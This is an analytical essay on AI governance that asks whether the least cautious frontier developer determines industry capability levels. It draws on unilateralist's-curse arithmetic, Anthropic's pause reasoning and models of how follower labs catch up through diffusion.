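# Does the most permissive AI developer set the capability level for the whole industry?

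## What the question means: developers, compute and the strongest system

A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems. Each one decides how much computing power to spend on its next system, how capable to make it and who can use it. They disagree about how much caution the work requires. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest American developers, both point to models whose testing or release they paused for safety reasons, as Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. The worry is that a less careful company will build the same thing anyway. The least careful company would then determine how capable the world's strongest AI is, and the other companies' caution would affect only who owns it.

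The most capable general-purpose AI systems are usually called "frontier AI". Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, uses a common definition of frontier models as those that can do a wide variety of tasks and at least match the most advanced models of the day. A frontier developer is a company that builds such models or has the chips, money and staff to do so soon. A company can drop out of this group if its models stop improving while others advance.

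### Who can reach the frontier

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes one of the most popular rankings, the Intelligence Index. The version introduced on 27 October combines nine tests and weights office work, coding, science and general knowledge equally (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In late November 2026, Anthropic was first and the best Chinese model was 18 points behind, according to Tom's Hardware (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*). OpenAI's new model had taken second place on 17 November, scoring five points more than its predecessor's 57 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google took third place a day later (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

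| Developer | Country | Best-scoring model | Score | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | late November | Tom's Hardware |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 17 November | Artificial Analysis |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 18 November | Artificial Analysis |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | late November | Tom's Hardware |
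| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 27 October | Artificial Analysis |
| Zhipu | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 27 October | Artificial Analysis |

Meta belongs in the upper half of this list; Tom's Hardware places it between Anthropic and Moonshot. SpaceX AI, which makes the Grok models, is also a plausible contender. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted it in July among the American companies working on models of about ten trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), several times the size of the largest Chinese model. In China, Alibaba and Xiaomi also compete. Many Chinese releases are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

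The ranking of AI developers changes quickly. Google had gone more than seven months without a new model above its light "Flash" class when it released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model matched OpenAI's best, scored 23 points above Google's previous large model and returned the company to the top three. A company's rank on a given day is therefore a weak guide to who could be first six months later. Its access to computing power matters more, and Chinese developers are more constrained there. American export controls restrict their access to the best chips, and domestic substitutes are far behind. Tom's Hardware credits Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT with 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running models.

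### From compute to capability

"Compute" means chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Developers combine it with data and methods to build models. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer runs trillions of text fragments through a model and adjusts its parameters until it predicts the next fragment well. Caputo explains that this was such an attractive business because prediction error falls along a known curve as compute and data grow (the "scaling laws"), so a company can estimate roughly how good a model will be before paying for it. Compute and data have to grow in proportion, though, because extra chips make up for missing data only up to a point.

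Early in 2025 that point seemed close. Caputo cited an estimate that the world had about 300 trillion text fragments, of which leading models already used around 15 trillion, and press reports that the largest companies were disappointed with their latest big pretraining runs. Those companies turned to "reasoning", in which the model uses more compute while it works on an answer. So developers can change their methods while compute remains the main input. Competitors can copy a method, unlike a chip, and this matters a great deal for the question.

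Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a leading and a following country, puts the relation in one line:

pace of progress = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the total compute, x is the share of it used to make stronger models, and F is the capability reached so far. φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises with F because better models help researchers build the next ones. The exponent ε determines how much extra compute speeds up research. Gan sets it at one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. This value is an illustrative assumption, and changing it would change every number derived from it.

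### A dial, with several hands on it

Under this formula, a developer can slow its capability research by any amount, up to a complete halt. In Gan's model, every developer splits its compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5 per cent to safety. A developer that cuts the capability research share from 50 to 12.5 per cent still trains stronger models, but at half the pace.

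Laws sometimes set thresholds for training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless shown otherwise, and its provider takes on extra duties. The threshold does not limit how much compute developers can use.

Developers make more choices after training. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse, goes to all paying subscribers, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos 5.2. A released model's performance also depends on its effort setting. In Artificial Analysis's October tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task.

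Restraint is a developer's choice to train, use or release less capable systems than it could, so a delay caused by a shortage of chips is not restraint. For example, Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Zhipu pushed back its releases because it could not get enough advanced chips.

A permissive developer is one willing to build or release a more capable system than others would with the same safeguards. The definition has to include safeguards because a company that releases a very strong model behind heavy protections may be less permissive than one that releases a weaker model with none. The developer with the strongest model isn't necessarily the most permissive, since a company can lead through better methods or more chips. Anthropic leads, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it has deliberately slowed down, with six extra weeks for each new model, an announcement that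 *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) relayed from AFP. Anthropic has an interest in describing itself this way, but leading and slowing down are at least compatible.

### Three meanings of "the level"

People can mean different things by "the level of the industry." The frontier level is the capability of the strongest AI system that any developer has at a given date, whether or not outsiders know about it. The released level is the capability of the strongest system the public can use. The typical level is the capability that most developers reach.

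Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, shows how far apart these levels can be. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to it from 24 February, though perhaps not to quite the version Anthropic later described. Anthropic launched it to selected partners on 7 April through Project Glasswing, and released the first public model of its class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. The frontier level was therefore about this high in February, and the released level reached it fifteen weeks later. The typical level took longer still. Extending July's trend lines, scaling01 expected the best Chinese models to get there around 7 March 2027, give or take a few months.

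The released level can also fall. On 16 June, a week after its launch, Fable 5 was unavailable, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranked it first in a test of real-world work tasks with 1818 points. The best model that customers could use, Claude Opus 4.8, had 1638. Anthropic still had the stronger system, so the frontier level had not changed.

Which meaning matters depends on the danger being considered. Gan separates the hazard of having a model of a given capability in use from the hazard of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. The training hazard depends on the frontier level and exists even if the developer releases nothing. Misuse by the public depends on the released level. The typical level bears on how many companies, with how many different standards, have such a system. A developer that trains a model and withholds it lowers only the released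 level, so an argument that restraint "works" or "fails" can depend on which level the speaker means.

### One scale for capability

All of this treats capability as a single quantity, which is a simplification. In October no model led all nine tests in the Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first overall and led three tests, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind overall, led a test of work in a computer terminal. The gap between models also depends on which tests are chosen. When Artificial Analysis replaced several tests that month, the gap between the leader and the best Chinese model grew from 3 points to 12 without any change by either company.

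Epoch AI, a research institute, builds its single scale more carefully. Its Capabilities Index, as scaling01 explains it, borrows a statistical method from school examinations. Each test gets two numbers, one for its difficulty and one for how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones, and a model's capability is the value that best predicts all its results together. This makes the weights much less arbitrary, but a model that is brilliant at coding and mediocre at biology still gets one number. One number is usually enough for asking whether one developer's restraint changes what the strongest system can do, though the answer could differ between, say, cyberattacks and medicine.

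### Raw lead and catch-up time

"Lead" can mean two things. Raw lead is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped, so it is a forecast about a situation that may never occur. The two are equal only in a special case, so a company six months ahead could not necessarily pause for six months before anyone caught up.

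Take a leader and a follower who both advance by one point a month, with the leader six points ahead. The raw lead is six months. Suppose that the follower, with nothing to learn from the leader, would manage only 0.2 points a month; this is its own research pace. The other 0.8 points come from diffusion, the progress a follower makes because of what the leader has already done, whether through published methods, hired staff or the leader's products. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Now the leader stops. As the gap narrows there is less left to learn, and the follower slows down:

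| Months after the leader stops | Gap in points | Follower's pace (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

After six months the follower still has almost a third of the gap to close. Catch-up takes about twelve months, twice the raw lead. In Gan's formula the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (0.133 in this example) and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops (here 4). If the follower learned nothing from the leader, u would be zero and catch-up would take as long as the raw lead. The more the follower depends on the leader, the longer catch-up takes relative to the raw lead.

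Gan's main scenario also assumes a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time. These figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements, and Gan infers the large share of diffusion from them. Catch-up time can also be shorter than the lag. In the full version of the model, where compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Catch-up time also shrinks during a pause. If both sides stop for a year while their data centres keep growing, a follower who then breaks the pause needs 8.6 months to reach the leader's frozen level, compared with 12 at the start.

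If only the leading developer holds back, its restraint can keep the frontier level where it is only until a rival catches up. Three positions differ on what happens before then and on who else might respond. Under the maximum rule, the frontier level equals the highest level any single developer chooses and can afford, so restraint by the others leaves it unchanged. In the second position, the leader's choices are decisive because the others advance largely by learning from it and slow down when it does. In the third, competition moves everyone together, because developers speed up or loosen their rules in response to their rivals. Haste in one company therefore spreads to the rest, and restraint may spread too.

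## The case that the most permissive developer sets the level

The simplest argument for the maximum rule assumes that everyone means well. Suppose that several people could each, acting alone, do something that affects everybody, and each honestly judges whether it would do good. If it would in fact do harm, most of them will probably see this and decline. But the larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody misjudges and goes ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. In one of its examples, twenty countries are each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and releases the particles, which lowers the average global temperature by almost one degree.

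If each of N people acts with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)^N. The chance that somebody does is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With five people and a 10 per cent chance of error each, P is 41 per cent. With ten people it is 65 per cent. In the paper, p depends on how wrong people tend to be. Each person estimates the initiative's value with a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the estimate is above zero. When the true value is −1, one person alone goes ahead 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of four people does so about half the time. Nobody is selfish or reckless, and the errors are as often too low as too high. The group still leans towards action because one person's underestimate has no effect once someone else has acted on an overestimate.

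A single pessimist can also block an agreement that needs everyone's cooperation, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If five developers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping to a joint pause, the chance that all five would keep to it would be only 59 per cent.

### From yes or no to a dial

The paper models a choice between acting and not acting, not choices of degree such as how many particles to release or how much compute to use. It comes closest in a remark that as a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, while its highest estimate tends to rise further above it. For AI developers the highest estimate is the relevant one, so the argument needs a version that covers choices of degree.

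Setting a dial is equivalent to answering a series of yes-or-no questions about whether anyone should go past each notch. A developer that chooses a level has answered yes at every notch below it and no at every notch above. The frontier is past a given notch if at least one developer answered yes there, so the formula above applies at each notch, with a smaller p at higher ones.

To get numbers, suppose there is a right amount of training compute, the amount that would be best for everyone given the current safeguards. Every developer aims at it and misses by a random error e:

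developer's level = right level × 2^e

An error of 1 means twice the right level, and an error of −1 means half. If the error e is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about two-thirds of developers land between half and double the right level. The frontier is the right level times 2 to the power of the highest error. The highest error averages 0.85 for three developers, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

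| Developers | Typical frontier (right level = 1) | Chance that the frontier is over twice the right level | Typical frontier if the highest developer drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 16% | – |
| 3 | 1.8 | 40% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 58% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 82% | 2.0 |

With five developers, the frontier typically overshoots by a factor of 2.2 even though the average developer is exactly right. If any of the four lower developers halves its compute or closes down, the frontier doesn't change. If the highest developer drops out, the second highest sets the frontier, and the overshoot falls to a factor of 1.4. If the highest developer only cuts back, the frontier falls in proportion until it reaches the level of the second highest, typically about 1.6 times lower, and further cuts have no effect on it.

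The factor of 2 is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. For five developers, the overshoot would be a factor of 1.6 if the standard deviation were a factor of 1.5, and a factor of 5 if it were a factor of 4. So the case is strongest where developers disagree most about what is safe. These figures are for compute, and capability increases less than proportionally with compute. With the exponent of one half that Gan uses for illustration, 2.2 times the compute speeds up research by a factor of about 1.5.

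In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give the "right level" a more concrete meaning. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between zero and full, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed pace as alignment research and institutions improve. The capability frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can occur at any time and would end both firms' profits, whichever firm built the system. Risk therefore depends on the highest capability level rather than the average.

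The frontier is by definition the highest level anyone has reached. The maximum rule adds the claim that when one developer holds back, the others carry on as before. The worked example assumes this, because its five errors are independent and stay fixed when a developer drops out, but both rival positions reject it.

### The limit of means

Cooling the planet with particles in the atmosphere is a convenient example because it is cheap enough that a single state that believes itself in peril could essentially do it alone. Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, called this a "free driver" problem. The country that wants the most cooling can then set the level for everyone, and it may want more because its climate or interests differ from other countries', not because it has made a mistake.

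Frontier AI is expensive. A company may be willing to train a system far beyond everyone else's and lack the chips to do it. The rule therefore needs a second condition, and each developer's level becomes the lower of two numbers, what it chooses and what it can afford. The frontier is the highest of these levels. Here is an invented case, again with the right level at 1:

| Developer | Level it would choose | Level it can afford | Level it builds |
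|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| E | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

E is the most permissive developer, but D sets the frontier, at 1.6. If D stopped, the frontier would fall to E's 1.2, not rise to the 3.0 that E would like. So in this case the most permissive developer does not set the level, at least for now. But E's resources may grow. If its compute doubled every six months, the rate at which Gan lets compute grow, E would pass D's level after two and a half months and reach the 3.0 it wants after eight. A shortage of money or chips can delay a permissive developer without changing the level it wants.

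Developer A could build the strongest system of all but builds the weakest. If A cut back further, the frontier would not change, as the maximum rule predicts. But if A built the strongest system it could, the frontier would rise from 1.6 to 4.0, so its restraint does keep the frontier from going higher. The rule implies that cautious developers cannot lower the frontier by themselves, but not that they might as well build everything they can.

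Only developers with the means to go well past the right level count towards N. About five American companies currently have them. Including Chinese developers would bring the number towards ten, but most of them run short of chips before they get that far. For current AI, the typical overshoot in the example is therefore nearer to 2 than to 3.

### Anthropic's version of the argument

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, makes this case from inside a leading developer. It describes how AI systems are taking over more of the work of building their successors, and argues that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, because society and safety research need time to keep up. But it is sceptical about one company slowing down alone. A company could pause immediately, but "it would change who the front-runner is" and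 would not start the wider deliberation that Favaro and Clark think is missing. They warn that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

They instead want several well-resourced developers in several countries to pause together, each able to check that the others have really stopped. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause on those terms. They admit that checking is hard. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly carries on while the others pause could take the lead. They count only "well-resourced" developers, and they expect compute to matter more in future. They argue that if AI systems ever design their own successors, the pace will depend entirely on the supply of compute and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods.

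Anthropic had already changed its own rules on similar grounds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by an AI governance research centre, the first version of the company's safety policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. The version of 24 February 2026 replaced this approach, and GovAI identifies a collective action problem as the main justification. Anthropic argues in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the companies with the poorest safeguards would "set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The company therefore separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will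 not promise to follow alone.

This is the clearest statement of the maximum rule by a company in a position to act on it. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen", though it considers it likely enough to prepare for. Its February text contains the same sentence. The argument is therefore a forecast, and Anthropic offers no past case in which a developer paused and a careless rival took over.

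It also mixes claims about the frontier level with claims about who leads. The maximum rule concerns only the level, which under that rule would be as high without Anthropic as with it. The argument makes two separate claims about the leader: that the new front-runner would be less careful, and that Anthropic would lose its chance to do useful safety research. Someone could accept both and still think that Anthropic's pause would lower the frontier for a time, as it would in the five-developer example if Anthropic had made the highest choice. Scientific American noted that Anthropic was calling for brakes in a race in which it remained a front-runner, and a lone pause has the most effect from that position. Anthropic would presumably reply that the effect is short because rivals are still advancing.

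Many others in the industry share this conclusion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories accept that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any single company from slowing down. American companies and officials also fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

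The petition's reasoning differs slightly from the curse, which can arise from disagreement alone, without competition. A company that fears losing customers may go ahead even if it agrees with its cautious rivals about the danger. The result is the same in both cases if the others carry on regardless, but the remedies differ. Sharing evidence might settle a disagreement about risk, but it would do little for a company worried about its revenue.

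### Developers who allow for the curse

In an auction for something of uncertain value, such as an oil field, the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimates its value, and so tends to pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. Rational bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their own estimates, and a sensible AI developer should also know about the curse and correct for it.

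Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own problem. One person's decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else has declined. So before acting, each person should consider what it would mean if all the others had looked at the question and said no, which is usually that the person who wanted to act was mistaken. In a version of their model where people also have prior expectations about the initiative's value, each of two people should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. Similarly, each of the five developers in the dial example should use about 45 per cent of the compute it believes to be right. The highest of the five amounts would then typically be the right one.

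This works in theory, but each developer has to know roughly how many others there are and how large everyone's errors tend to be, and Bostrom and colleagues themselves think that such calculations are typically infeasible for real people. Every developer also has to apply the correction. If four of the five cut their level to 45 per cent of their estimate and the fifth follows its own judgement, the frontier typically overshoots by a factor of about 1.3. That is well down from 2.2, but most of the remaining error comes from the least cautious developer.

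Incentives are a bigger difficulty. The correction for the curse assumes that everybody wants the same thing. A bidder who overpays for an oil field bears the loss, but a developer that goes too far keeps the revenue while most of the harm falls on other people. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted society's losses. The 2013 working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) notes that self-interested people can go wrong because their interests differ from the common good or because they overestimate what they stand to gain. In the worked example, self-interest would push all five choices upwards. If it doubled each of them, the typical frontier would be 4.5 times the right level.

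A developer correcting for the curse would treat other developers' caution as evidence of danger and become more careful. Anthropic, in its policy, instead treats its rivals' expected boldness as a reason not to bind itself. Neither response is foolish, but only the first reduces the overshoot. The objection therefore shows that developers could avoid the curse in principle, but it gives little reason to expect that they will.

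### Errors in common

The formula assumes that the developers' errors are independent, but developers read the same papers, hire from the same pool of researchers and use many of the same tests, so they are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in their 2013 paper that real actors' information will probably not be independent, and that allowing for this makes the model far more complex.

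As a simple example, suppose that half of the variance in each developer's error is shared and half is its own. The typical overshoot for five developers then falls from 2.2 to 1.8, and to 1.3 if the highest developer drops out. When nine-tenths of the variance is shared, the overshoot for five developers is only 1.3 even with the highest one included. The number of developers matters less when they are more alike, because the most permissive one differs less from the rest.

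This is a good objection to the size of the overshoot in the example, but the frontier is still the highest level chosen, even if the choices lie close together. Shared errors are also dangerous because they do not cancel out. With half the variance shared, the shared error alone raises every developer's level by a factor of 1.6 or more about one time in six. Developers would not discover such a mistake by comparing notes, since they would all have made it.

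Developers can also share an error in the direction of caution. If all five were too cautious by a factor of 2, the typical frontier would be only 1.1 times the right level, and the boldest developer would have made everyone better off. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blog essay, makes a similar argument from history. It cites people such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who acted against the prevailing opinion of their time, and argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the costs. A reader replies in a comment that such people often disagreed with the majority about values, whereas the curse concerns people who share a goal but differ on the facts. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have been good on balance in the past, because other pressures held people back too much. These arguments are about whether the frontier is too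 high and don't affect the question of who sets it.

### An argument that suits its users

The maximum rule is a convenient belief for a company that wants to keep building, because it implies that somebody else will build the same thing anyway. A commentary from Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation close to a trillion dollars, days before it published its essay. A company in that position has a strong reason to explain why it can't stop on its own. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes how the reasoning spreads. Each developer may believe that it is more careful than all its competitors, which can be true of at most one of them, and so conclude that it should keep going.

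Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but that doesn't make the arithmetic wrong. Part of its position also runs against that interest, since it says it would pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. But that offer commits the company to little until somebody builds a system for checking, and Anthropic writes as though none exists yet. Its statements are weak evidence about what rivals would do and better evidence about how Anthropic itself would behave.

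The belief that a rival will do it anyway can also be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues tell the story of physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic programme. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. He had reasoned the way developers do now, and the weak point was his estimate of what the other side was doing.

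A developer can judge what the rule allows more precisely if it knows its place in the ranking. One that is well behind the leader can move up to the leader's level without raising the frontier. The rule therefore excuses it from the charge of making the strongest system stronger, but not from other risks, such as adding one more company that has to keep a dangerous system safe. The developer with the highest level doesn't have this excuse, because its own choice sets the frontier, and stopping would hold the frontier down until a rival caught up.

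## The case that the leader pulls the others along

The maximum rule assumes that when one developer holds back, its rivals carry on as before. Many people who watch the Chinese AI companies doubt this. If followers get much of their progress from the leader, they slow down when it does.

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it, and who slows down when the boat slows. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind another to save energy. The two comparisons lead to different predictions about what happens if the leader stops. The skier would sink, while the cyclist would lose the shelter but could still pedal and ride past.

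AI companies can benefit from a leader's work in several ways. The most discussed is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower can also adopt an efficient method once the leader's experiments have shown that it works, pick up ideas from the leader's blog posts and staff, or steal its secrets. It can also save money by waiting. Frontier developers pay a premium for the newest training data and practice tasks, which often sell for far less a few months later. In a hypothetical from ChinaTalk, one of two identical companies waits and buys the same material for a tenth of the price. It gets the same results from training and has money left for other things. All these advantages shrink as a follower gets closer, because the leader has done less that the follower hasn't already done.

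Some writers conclude that slowing AI development in one country could slow it worldwide. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. MTS Live's *America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, suggests that slowing American models might be enough without any treaty, though its author calls this speculation. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 1 December 2026) proposes asking what the gap would be if the United States slowed down, and divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States.

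### How a follower catches up

Gan's model of a follower has the same two parts:

follower's pace = a + δ × G

Here a is the follower's own research pace, G is the gap, and δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month.

Suppose the leader stops. Each point of the gap that the follower closes leaves it less to learn and takes δ off its pace, so the pace shrinks at the rate δ. At the moment of the halt the pace is a + δG. This equals a × (1 + u), where u = δG/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research. When the follower draws level, diffusion has ended and the pace is just a. The catch-up time T is therefore the time the pace takes to fall by a factor of 1 + u:

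T = ln(1 + u) / δ

The raw lead is G / (a + δG) months, the time the follower would need if it could hold its pace after the leader stopped. Catch-up takes longer than that by this factor:

T / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

The factor is 1.4 when diffusion and the follower's own research contribute equally, and 2 when diffusion contributes about four times as much. A follower with no research of its own would close part of the remaining gap every month but never fully catch up. Any follower that does some research of its own eventually passes a leader that has stopped for good.

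### What a halt costs the frontier

The numbers below are illustrative. They are calculated from a simplified version of the model in which research paces stay constant, and are not results from Gan's paper. One point is the progress the leader makes in a month at full pace.

With the six-month raw lead and twelve-month catch-up time in Gan's main scenario, the factor is 2 and u is about 3.9. The follower's own research then supplies about a fifth of its pace, or 0.2 points a month. The frontier level doesn't move for twelve months after the halt. Then the follower takes the lead and, with nobody left to learn from, continues at 0.2 points a month. Twenty-four months after the halt, the frontier has gained about 2.4 months' worth of progress instead of 24.

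A rival that is one month behind, and whose progress doesn't depend on the leader's, reaches the leader's level after a month and continues at full pace. After 24 months, the frontier has gained 23 months' worth of progress. The halt therefore delays the frontier by one month, which is almost exactly what the maximum rule predicts.

These two followers differ in how far behind the leader they are and how much they depend on it. The table varies lag and dependence separately.

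| Raw lead (months) | Own research as a share of the follower's pace | Catch-up time (months) | Frontier's gain 24 months after the halt (months' worth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 12.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 50% | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 100% | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 20% | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 23.0 |

How much the follower depends on the leader matters more than how far behind it is. If the dependent follower were one month behind instead of six, the frontier would gain only about two more months' worth of progress. If it stayed six months behind but did all its own research, the frontier would gain almost sixteen more months' worth. This is because the distance determines when the follower takes the lead, but the follower's own research determines how fast the frontier moves after that.

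### Slowing down without stopping

A leader can also slow down. If it advances at a steady pace v, the gap moves towards (v − a)/δ, the size at which the leader widens it each month by as much as the follower closes it. Under Gan's overtaking condition, the follower never overtakes if v is at least a, the pace of the follower's own research. If v is below a, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches the end of the capability scale first. The leader doesn't have to match the follower's current pace, most of which may come from the leader.

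Here are four choices for a leader in the example with the six-month lead, again at constant research paces:

| Leader's pace (points a month) | Frontier's gain after 24 months (points) | Gap at that time (points) | Catch-up time at that time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full pace) | 24.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.203 (equal to the follower's own research) | 4.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
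| 0 | 2.4 | Follower ahead | – |

The leader's pull is clearest when it halves its pace, because the follower's pace also falls towards half over a year or two. But slowing down reduces the leader's safety margin even if nobody overtakes it. At half pace, the catch-up time falls from twelve months to about seven, so the leader has less time to react if the follower speeds up.

In Gan's full model, where research accelerates, the leader needs very little research compute to stay ahead. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at 13.1 per cent of the leader's full pace. Because pace grows with the square root of compute, the leader can match the follower's pace with 1.7 per cent of its usual research compute. Half of the leader's compute normally goes to capability research, so this is 0.86 per cent of its total. If the leader spends only 0.5 per cent of its compute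 on capability research and a larger share on safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

A leader that falls behind can also regain the lead. In one run of the model, the leader stops advancing for 36 months and the follower passes it. The leader then restarts with all the compute it has added in the meantime and, in month 39.6, becomes the first to build a system that surpasses human scientists in every field.

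These results concern the development of stronger systems, but a developer can also finish a model and delay its release. If followers learn mainly from products they can use, a six-month delay keeps new material from them for six months while the leader continues its own research. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve America's true lead, and possibly to widen it. Such delays would slow the rise of the typical level without lowering the frontier level.

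### What the numbers rest on

Nobody has measured a or δ directly. Gan fits them to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, which puts China's raw lag at about four to eight months and its catch-up time at "approximately a year". With a six-month lag, diffusion then accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start, a figure Gan calls "model-implied".

The fitted share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion depends heavily on the raw lead. With a twelve-month catch-up and constant research paces, Gan finds that this share is 94 per cent if the lead is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight. In the worked example, the frontier's gain 24 months after a halt would then range from 0.7 to 5 months' worth of progress. The argument depends mostly on the twelve-month figure, which comes from a group that favours slowing down.

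Compute gives a rough check on the 81 per cent. Gan's follower does as much of its own research as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, and Chinese companies appear to have much more than that. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China in total. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

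On that estimate, the Chinese company's own research would run at slightly more than half the leader's pace, four times Gan's figure. With a six-month lead and constant paces, it would catch a halted leader in about eight months. The frontier would gain about eight months' worth of progress in 24, so the halt would still remove about two-thirds of the progress. The leader would need about 14 per cent of its compute, instead of less than one per cent, to avoid being passed. Parrack's estimate leaves out differences in staff and methods, so it is not conclusive, but it suggests that Gan's main scenario overstates the pull. So does Gan's own sensitivity test, in which catch-up takes 7.6 months when the follower's own research runs at 42 per cent of the leader's pace.

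The model also treats the follower's own research as growing with compute and capability in the same way whatever the leader does. In practice, a company with nothing left to copy might put more effort into its own work. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may already be doing so. According to the Hindustan Times, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation, because copying can keep narrowing the gap but is unlikely to let anyone surpass the leader. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. If other followers made the same choice during an American halt, *a* would rise and the frontier would move sooner and faster than in the example.

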